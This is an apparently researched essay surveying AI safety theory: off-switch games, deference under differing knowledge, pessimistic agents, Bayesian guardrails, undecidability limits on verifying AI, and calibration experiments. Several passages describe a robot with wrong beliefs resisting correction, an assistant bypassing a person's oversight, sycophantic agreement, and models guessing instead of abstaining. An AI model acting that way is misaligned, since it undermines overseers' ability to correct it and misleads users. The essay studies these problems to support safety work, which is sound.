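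If the robot's learning leads to the right goal, its resistance may do little harm. The essay warns that nobody knows how to write down initial beliefs that would lead the robot to that goal, even with unlimited evidence. A robot with the wrong initial beliefs would learn all it could, average over the uncertainty that remained, and pursue the resulting average like any fixed goal. It would also have a reason to resist people who tried to correct those beliefs.

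Designers cannot avoid this by making the goal impossible to learn. The robot has reason to defer only if it believes that people's decisions reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal from them. Leaving the robot unsure which of two goals is right doesn't help either. A robot unsure whether people want paperclips or staples would probably do better, by its own estimate, to fill half the universe with each than to let people do anything they are likely to choose.

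Defenders of the approach have a partial answer. The off-switch paper points out that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's values could still lack some fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The robot therefore has a reason to defer however much it learns about her values, unless it also learns all the relevant facts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead expresses the hope of designing "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". The essay accepts that such machines would need much less correction. The difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann identified, is that a goal and its opposite can fit the same behaviour.

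*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the preferences by treating the shutdown instruction as one of the things a person has preferences about, and by requiring these preferences to be independent of her preferences about everything else the robot does. The essay on deference suggests a stranger solution, which is to build an agent that expects its final conclusion to be wrong however much evidence it considers, and that takes people's attempt to shut it down as a sign that it is wrong. Nobody had worked out how to build one when the essay was written.

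### When the person and the robot know different things

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, even when both want the same outcome.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

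| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The best joint strategy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

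An assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. An assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Between these extremes, however, giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less, as Garber and colleagues showed by constructing such cases. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect.

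These strategies give the person the best average outcome as measured by the model's payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, so the best strategy in the model could still be bad for her. They leave open how often their examples arise in practice, but their results show that better-informed overseers and better communication are not enough, by themselves, to guarantee that an AI system defers.

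### Pessimistic agents

An agent can also use its uncertainty to avoid unfamiliar actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), an agent assigns a probability to each of its world models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the course of action with the best worst case across the selected models.

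Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. They assign a new action values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and all three assign a familiar action 0.5. The new action has the higher average, 0.577. With β at 0.95, the agent considers the first two models, finds a worst case of 0.1 for the new action, and chooses the familiar one. If the second model had assigned the new action 0.6, the agent would have taken it, even though the third model assigns it 0. A high enough β would also include the third model.

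An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. The agent regularly estimates how well the mentor would do in its place. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero.

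This agent also stops deferring, but a different theorem supports its safety. For any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause that event. They don't have to know in advance which event to fear. The theorem doesn't protect against harms that have happened before, and it rules out unprecedented benefits as well as disasters.

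The proofs assume that the true world is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make the list long enough for this to be a mild assumption, but the exact calculations then become intractable. They hope that approximations will keep the guarantee, but this is a conjecture. Later experiments have tried simpler forms of pessimism on reward models.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a separate system that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. The system has a set of theories about the world. Each has a posterior probability, which is its probability given the data D, and each predicts how likely a proposed action x is to cause harm H. Averaging the predictions is risky, because the true theory may be in the minority. Relying on the most alarming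 theory is safe but would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues instead choose the theory that scores highest on

$$P(\tau \mid D)\times P(H \mid x,\tau,D)$$

where τ is a theory. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, and another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The average prediction is about 0.06. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the system adopts the second theory and reports a risk of 0.5.

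When the data are independent draws from one fixed source, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. From then on, the chosen theory never understates the risk. Its posterior times its predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the same product for the true theory. Since its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its predicted probability of harm must be at least as high. The theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

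An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues give bounds that hold with some chosen probability. The idea can be seen from a standard result. If the data come from the true theory τ*, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it has not fallen that far,

$$P(H \mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\frac{\max_\tau\, P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x,\tau,D)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

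With a prior of 1 per cent for the true theory and δ at 5 per cent, the denominator is 0.0005. The system could then certify that an action's risk is below 1 per cent only if every theory that predicts harm with certainty had a posterior below 5 in a million. Such a guarantee could therefore block many harmless actions. Designers also don't know which theory is true, so they have to assume a minimum for its prior.

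These results need a prior that gives the true theory some weight, posteriors that can be computed in practice, and a definition of harm. The definition may be in ordinary language, with its ambiguities treated as further uncertainty. But if harm never appears in the data, two theories can predict all the same observations and still differ on what is harmful, and no amount of data will show which is right. An agent might also find a way to cause harm that goes unrecorded.

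In 2025 Bengio and a larger group proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions with calibrated probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. Bengio founded an organisation, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another agent's actions and blocks any whose risk exceeds a threshold. The harm bound is part of the theoretical case for such a guardrail. The theorems specify what the guardrail would have to estimate, but they are not evidence that a neural network can estimate it accurately enough.

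### Why calibration about values is harder

All these designs need calibrated probabilities, and some of these are about ordinary facts, such as whether a piece of code will crash a computer. The designers can check those probabilities, just as researchers check language models on questions with known answers.

Designers have no answer key for checking whether an action is good for someone. They can ask her, but her reply is a human judgement and may be wrong. A system can therefore be calibrated about her approval and still be badly wrong about what is good for her.

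The off-switch example shows how much this matters. Suppose the person allows 66 per cent of a robot's proposed actions, each of which is worth either +10 or −20. Three different sets of beliefs predict this figure exactly:

| Share of actions that are good | How often the person errs | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 | Wait |
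| 0.9 | 0.3 | 7 | 5.7 | Act |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −11 | −12.3 | Switch off |

All three robots are perfectly calibrated about the person's decisions, but one defers to her, one overrides her and one shuts itself down. Observing more decisions of the same kind would only confirm the 66 per cent figure.

Telling the three apart requires knowing how often the person errs. Designers could compare her quick decisions with those she makes after a month's reflection, or with the verdict of a panel that has more time and better information. If the slower judgements are more accurate, the comparison gives a useful estimate of e. But the claim that they are more accurate is itself a judgement about values, and the designers have no independent record to check it against.

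## Theorems on the limits of proof, and on reasoning without one

Proof would be the strongest assurance that a guardrail or a shutdown module works. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no program can supply such proofs in every case. The theorems support much less than several recent papers conclude, which is that nobody will ever be able to verify advanced AI.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

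In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a program H could, a programmer could write a program G that runs H on G's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops", so H would be wrong about G.

Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide which programs have it in every case. One such property is never deleting a user's files. Given any program M, a programmer can write a second program that runs M in isolation and then deletes the files. The second program deletes them if and only if M stops, so a perfect checker for deletion would also solve Turing's halting problem.

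Rice's theorem still allows three approaches. People can prove facts about particular programs, as they did for the central stages of CompCert. A checker can stay sound by answering "unknown" when it can't settle a case. Designers can also keep to programs they know how to verify, as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends. The paper proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given judge, and concludes that developers should build systems with guarantees from the ground up.

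*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AI system that can carry out every possible computation. This confuses one system with all systems, because whether a single program always behaves safely has a fixed answer, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. The conclusion is more plausible for an assistant that runs whatever code its users submit. Deciding which submissions will make it delete files is as hard as the halting problem, because users can submit any program.

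### Safe, trusted and general

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) claims that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. The claim depends on the paper's definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

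In the simplest case, a system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program P that runs A on P's own code, then loops forever if A answers "stops" and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it never answers "stops", because that answer would be false. P therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this by the same argument. Since A can't give the right answer to a problem that a human can solve, A is not an AGI. Showing A the proof wouldn't help, because P would loop if A accepted it.

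A person would do no better than A if P consulted her instead. She could never truthfully answer "stops", though an onlooker who trusted her could see that P does stop. A second AI system that trusted A could also solve P, and would fail only on the version of P that consulted it. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their theorem shows that every sound checker must sometimes answer "don't know", but not whether people need any of the programs it can't judge. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system judging them may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

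They also prove a version for calibrated systems, using a definition of calibration that requires accuracy on every program. If a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. For any such system, there is a program that provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time, but on which the system always abstains. This does not rule out forecasters who are calibrated in the usual sense, because they can still be badly wrong about one self-referential program.

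### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and argues that alignment through machine learning is logically impossible. The most solid of the paper's five lines of proof concerns how hard it is to check that a policy is safe. A policy turns inputs into outputs, and it is perfectly safe if no input leads to harm. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that is harmless on inputs that make the formula true and harmful on the rest, so the policy is perfectly safe exactly when every input makes the formula true. Deciding whether every input does so is coNP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists.

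Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to finite systems. But it too concerns all policies at once, and a designer can choose a policy whose safety is easy to prove.

Yao claims that the barrier remains when people tolerate a few errors. The proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, the error rate when one input among 2^m is harmful. Yao then argues that dangerous systems must fail less than once in a billion times, and that this requirement falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof does not cover this requirement once m reaches 30, because 2^−m is then below one in a billion. For smaller systems, there are at most about 540 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

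Random testing can also establish low error rates. About 3 billion trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails on fewer than one random input in a billion, however large m is. Random testing offers little protection against an adversary who searches for the rare harmful input, as Yao rightly expects capable AI systems to do. That is a good reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the hardness result concerns the worst policy, which developers don't have to build.

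Another of the five proofs concludes that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have measure zero, roughly meaning that they take up no volume, so training would almost never find one. This contradicts the proof's own assumption that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If a network has more than the required margin, continuity means that all networks with sufficiently similar weights do too, and these fill a positive volume. As supporting evidence, Yao reports that 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen policies met a looser standard of safety, but random sampling would essentially never find a member of a set with measure zero. In June 2025 Yao wrote that a check of the core theorems in Lean was in progress.

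Two of the three ways forward that Yao describes involve designing for proof, either by limiting systems to what people can verify or by developing systems that are safe by construction. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the hardness result against general guarantees of alignment, but accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

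### What a gatekeeper can guarantee

An AI assistant that writes programs needs something to decide which of them may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether such a gatekeeper could have two exact rulebooks, one covering every permitted program and the other every forbidden one. Each verdict must rest on finite evidence that a computer can check. The answer is no for three simple rules, unless the rules apply only to a program's first T steps:

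| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, for the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about T steps |

Running a program until it opens the safe confirms that it does, but a program that hasn't opened the safe yet may still do so. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but certifying that this short program never opens the safe would require a proof of the conjecture.

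Every sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook's checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. Since a sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, the search never ends and the program never does anything unsafe. When programs have a time limit, a similar construction defeats any checker that is much faster than running the program to the limit. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related bound for finding routes through large networks.

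Despite these limits, a gatekeeper can keep out dangerous programs by refusing whatever it can't certify, as long as it can certify the programs it must admit. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs that extend an operating system's kernel, works this way. Refusing a safe program makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

Pérez-Acle's simulations give some idea of how many useful programs a gatekeeper might refuse. Sound methods determined whether a program was safe for 98.2 per cent of 483,641 very short programs and were never wrong. In a separate sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs at the greatest length tried, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. But programs written to defeat a particular checker succeeded whenever that checker didn't use its full time budget. Random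 programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI system would write, so the share of useful programs that a real gatekeeper would refuse remains unknown.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, defends the approach by pointing out that designers choose what they build. He would let an AI system compute however it likes but require it to deliver a proof with each solution. A gatekeeper checks the proof, which is quick, and blocks the solution if the proof fails. Nobody has to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe, because the gatekeeper also blocks safe programs that lack a proof. This is a good answer to the undecidability theorems, but it doesn't show that useful systems have proofs that anyone can find, or that their specifications cover every harm. Those questions depend on how hard it is to verify neural networks and how well people can model the physical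 world.

### Trusting a successor

An AI system that relied on proof would face a further limit, the Löbian obstacle, when designing its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares built on their work.

Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system S proves that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same S. The agent can't predict the successor's individual actions, so it needs a general argument. Whatever the successor does, S will have proved that the action achieves the goal, and so the action will achieve it. The last step requires S to prove that its own proofs can be relied on. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, prevents this:

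$$\text{if } S \vdash \big(\mathrm{Prov}(X) \rightarrow X\big), \text{ then } S \vdash X$$

Here ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) is the statement that S proves X. S can therefore prove "if S proves X, then X is true" only when it can prove X. The agent can't endorse its successor's conclusions in general, only the individual conclusions that its own system can already prove.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then X". Suppose S proves that X is true if S proves X. Then the following argument works within S. If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves X, so X is true. This argument is a proof of L, so S proves L and therefore X.

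The agent could build a successor with a weaker system. If S₃ has an axiom that S₂ is sound, and S₂ has one that S₁ is sound, an agent using S₃ can trust a successor that uses S₂, which can trust one that uses S₁. But each generation can prove less than the last, and the sequence soon ends. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a partial workaround in which the agent may rewrite only some parts of its code, so that the new parts can reason but not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and constructs two logics that avoid the problem.

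The obstacle matters little to how developers choose new models today, because they rely on tests. It would matter for a system that required proof before changing itself. However, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent's proofs about its surroundings rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

### Calibrated beliefs about mathematics

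An agent without a proof of a statement could still assign it a probability. Standard probability theory makes this awkward because someone who is certain of some axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms, its probability must be 1, even if nobody has found the proof. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical sentences produce values that no program can compute. The most natural weakening they found doesn't make the values computable either.

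Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed another method in *Logical Induction* (2016). As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it, each sentence has a daily price, like a stock, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 0.3 means a probability of 30 per cent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the criterion that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit the prices. A strategy exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

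To see how this produces calibration, suppose a share in the claim that some uncomputed digit of π is a 7 always sells for 0.20. A trader sells one share, waits until someone computes the digit, and then sells a share on another digit. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, she gains 0.10 per share on average, and her total gain grows without limit. The price therefore has to approach 0.10, unless some fast method predicts the digits better than chance.

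Some sentences are never proved or disproved. If a share in a sentence paid out only when the sentence was proved, its price would measure whether the sentence is provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that simple logic still allows. An unprovable sentence can therefore keep a price above zero, and the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

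Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute prices that meet the criterion. Each day the program combines the orders of a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. This is too slow to be practical, because even 100 sentences can have 2^100 combinations of true and false to consider. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. A lemma in the 2016 paper shows that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the market meets the criterion, so the prices could be nonsense for the first million days. The theorem establishes that calibrated beliefs about unproved mathematics are possible, but it doesn't provide a usable method for obtaining them.

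### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often form confident opinions without proof, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to turn the way they do this into an algorithm. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from the principle that two quantities should count as independent until someone argues that they are linked. Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 uses, so the initial estimate is that both fail once in a million uses. If someone then discovers that both depend on a power supply that fails once in 2,000 uses, the estimate rises about 500-fold.

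The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is an example of what this reasoning can add to proof. Near 4 × 10^18, about one number in 43 is prime. An even number of that size is the sum of two smaller numbers in 2 × 10^18 ways. If the two numbers in each pair were prime independently of each other, about one pair in 43² would consist of two primes, or roughly a million billion pairs. The chance of having no such pair is negligible, and it shrinks as the numbers grow. This is a strong reason, though not a proof, to believe that the program will never open the safe.

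The same calculation gives the same result for odd numbers, but is badly wrong there. Two numbers with an odd sum must include an even one, and the only even prime is 2, so most odd numbers of that size are not the sum of two primes. For even numbers, the two numbers in a pair are both odd or both even, and accounting for this doubles the estimate. An estimate that ignores a dependence like this can assign a high probability to a false statement, whereas a correct proof cannot establish one.

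ARC wants a general "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a quantity and any arguments about it and returns a best guess, but nobody knows whether a satisfactory one exists. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that such an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If it expects further arguments to raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. The 2022 paper also suggests that an estimator could trust itself where a proof system can't. It could raise its estimate after learning that a good argument for a large value exists, without seeing the argument, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this.

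### Estimating rare outputs

A developer might want to know how often a model will do something disastrous that it has never done in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem in three small language models with one, two and four layers. For eight kinds of random text, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to find the true frequencies, and selected tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

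Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always finds no input that produces the token, so it gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of alternative. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, tests many similar inputs, and corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often those values would reach the region that produces the token.

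One version of activation extrapolation applies the presumption of independence. It splits the internal values for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any other, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the researchers scored each method by

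$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a setting where underestimating a danger is the worse mistake. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that triggers the behaviour. The search could fail if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password. Developers can already train the model on the triggering inputs they find. An estimate that doesn't need an example could help with the inputs they can't find, since developers could train the model to lower the estimated probability of the behaviour.

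However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the independence assumption can bias the estimate, because parts of a model's internal values can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

ARC's later work avoids sampling, but for much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. Its algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. It starts with a description of the inputs' distribution and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. The description includes averages,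 variances and the correlations between units, and the algorithm can add finer corrections when more accuracy is needed.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high accuracy, the algorithm needs time proportional to the network's width to reach a given average error, while sampling needs time proportional to the width squared. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

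These networks had random, untrained weights. Training links the parts of a network in ways that random weights do not, so the presumption of independence may work much less well on a trained model. The algorithm also becomes less efficient with more layers, and the theorem covers only networks whose units compute polynomials, though the experiments used a more common type. Wu and colleagues think this work could lead to models with a much lower risk of rare catastrophes. So far, the evidence from trained language models concerns single tokens in models of up to four layers, where the method that searched for examples did better.

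## Experiments on whether language models know how sure to be

Researchers have used questions with known answers to test whether language models can supply the calibrated probabilities that cautious agents and guardrails need.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60 per cent confident in another 100, of which 60 are right. Its error is

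$$\frac{100}{200}\times|0.70-0.90|+\frac{100}{200}\times|0.60-0.60|=0.10$$

Measured calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in half its answers and 50 per cent confident in the other half, and gets 70 per cent of each half right. Its error is 0.20 with separate bins, but zero with a single bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 70 per cent. Small samples can make the error too high. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 20 answers will often get 12 or 16 right instead of 14, which gives an error of 0.10.

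Calibration error also does not measure whether confidence is informative. A forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day can be well calibrated, even though the forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

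The Brier score combines both qualities in one penalty, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. With p at 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 per cent, 0.25 for stating 90 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true confidence. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper. The absolute difference between q and a is not proper, because a forecaster could lower the average penalty by exaggerating. With p at 0.7, it would be 0.42 for stating 70 per cent and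 only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

### How training changes calibration

The first results on language models were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were badly calibrated.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with the size of the model and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The model had to see all the options with letters beside them, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration significantly worse. On open questions, the model wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. These estimates were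 also well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples. The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, a model could partly distinguish the maths and coding problems it could solve from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these unfamiliar tasks were poorly calibrated.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, helps explain the good results. Training penalizes each prediction using the logarithmic score, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that if a model gave some group of texts too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error.

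Calibration of this kind doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. For a birthday it has never seen, the model's best option is to spread its probability over all the dates, so any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Its probabilities over text are calibrated, but the date alone doesn't show the user how uncertain the model is, so the user needs a separate, calibrated measure of confidence in the answer.

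Later training can undo the calibration that pretraining produces. RLHF and other kinds of reinforcement learning replace the logarithmic score with a reward for the answer, and that reward need not be a proper scoring rule. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

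Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models seemed miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after they changed the "temperature", a number that divides the model's log-odds. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 95 per cent between two options into 81 per cent. The damage also depends on how confidence is measured. According to a 2023 study cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the confidence that RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

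One suspected cause of poor calibration is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first had no further training, and the second was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. For the third, Sahoo added a user's wrong answer to each question. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point more for using words such as "definitely". All three versions then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions on school science, maths, history and moral scenarios.

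| Further training | Calibration error (95% interval) | Accuracy | Calibration error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Correct answers | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 54.9% | 0.042 |

These figures don't show the collapse mentioned in the paper's title. If sycophantic training had no effect, a difference as large as the one between the first and last rows would still arise 38 per cent of the time, and Sahoo acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

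Sahoo also used 200 of the questions to fit a correction to each model's probabilities and tested it on the other 800. Sahoo interprets the remaining difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as a lasting effect of the sycophantic training. But the model with no further training has the highest error after correction, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of roughly 0.04 by chance on 800 questions in 11 bins.

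The training may have been too weak to have much effect. In two of three examples Sahoo checked beforehand, the model corrected the user's wrong answer. Sahoo also estimates that confirming a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The hypothesis therefore remains open. One remedy Sahoo suggests would probably make matters worse, because penalising the plain gap between confidence and correctness rewards exaggeration.

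### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blame the way developers test models for encouraging them to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false claims.

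They propose a penalty for errors that depends on a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so answering pays only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80 per cent sure then gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2.

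Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that questions for language models should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. They also want developers to put these penalties into the tests they already compete on, because a few special tests for false claims can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. Researchers could then measure calibration from behaviour by checking whether the answers a model chooses to give at each confidence threshold are right often enough to meet it.

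Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. These models date from the second half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

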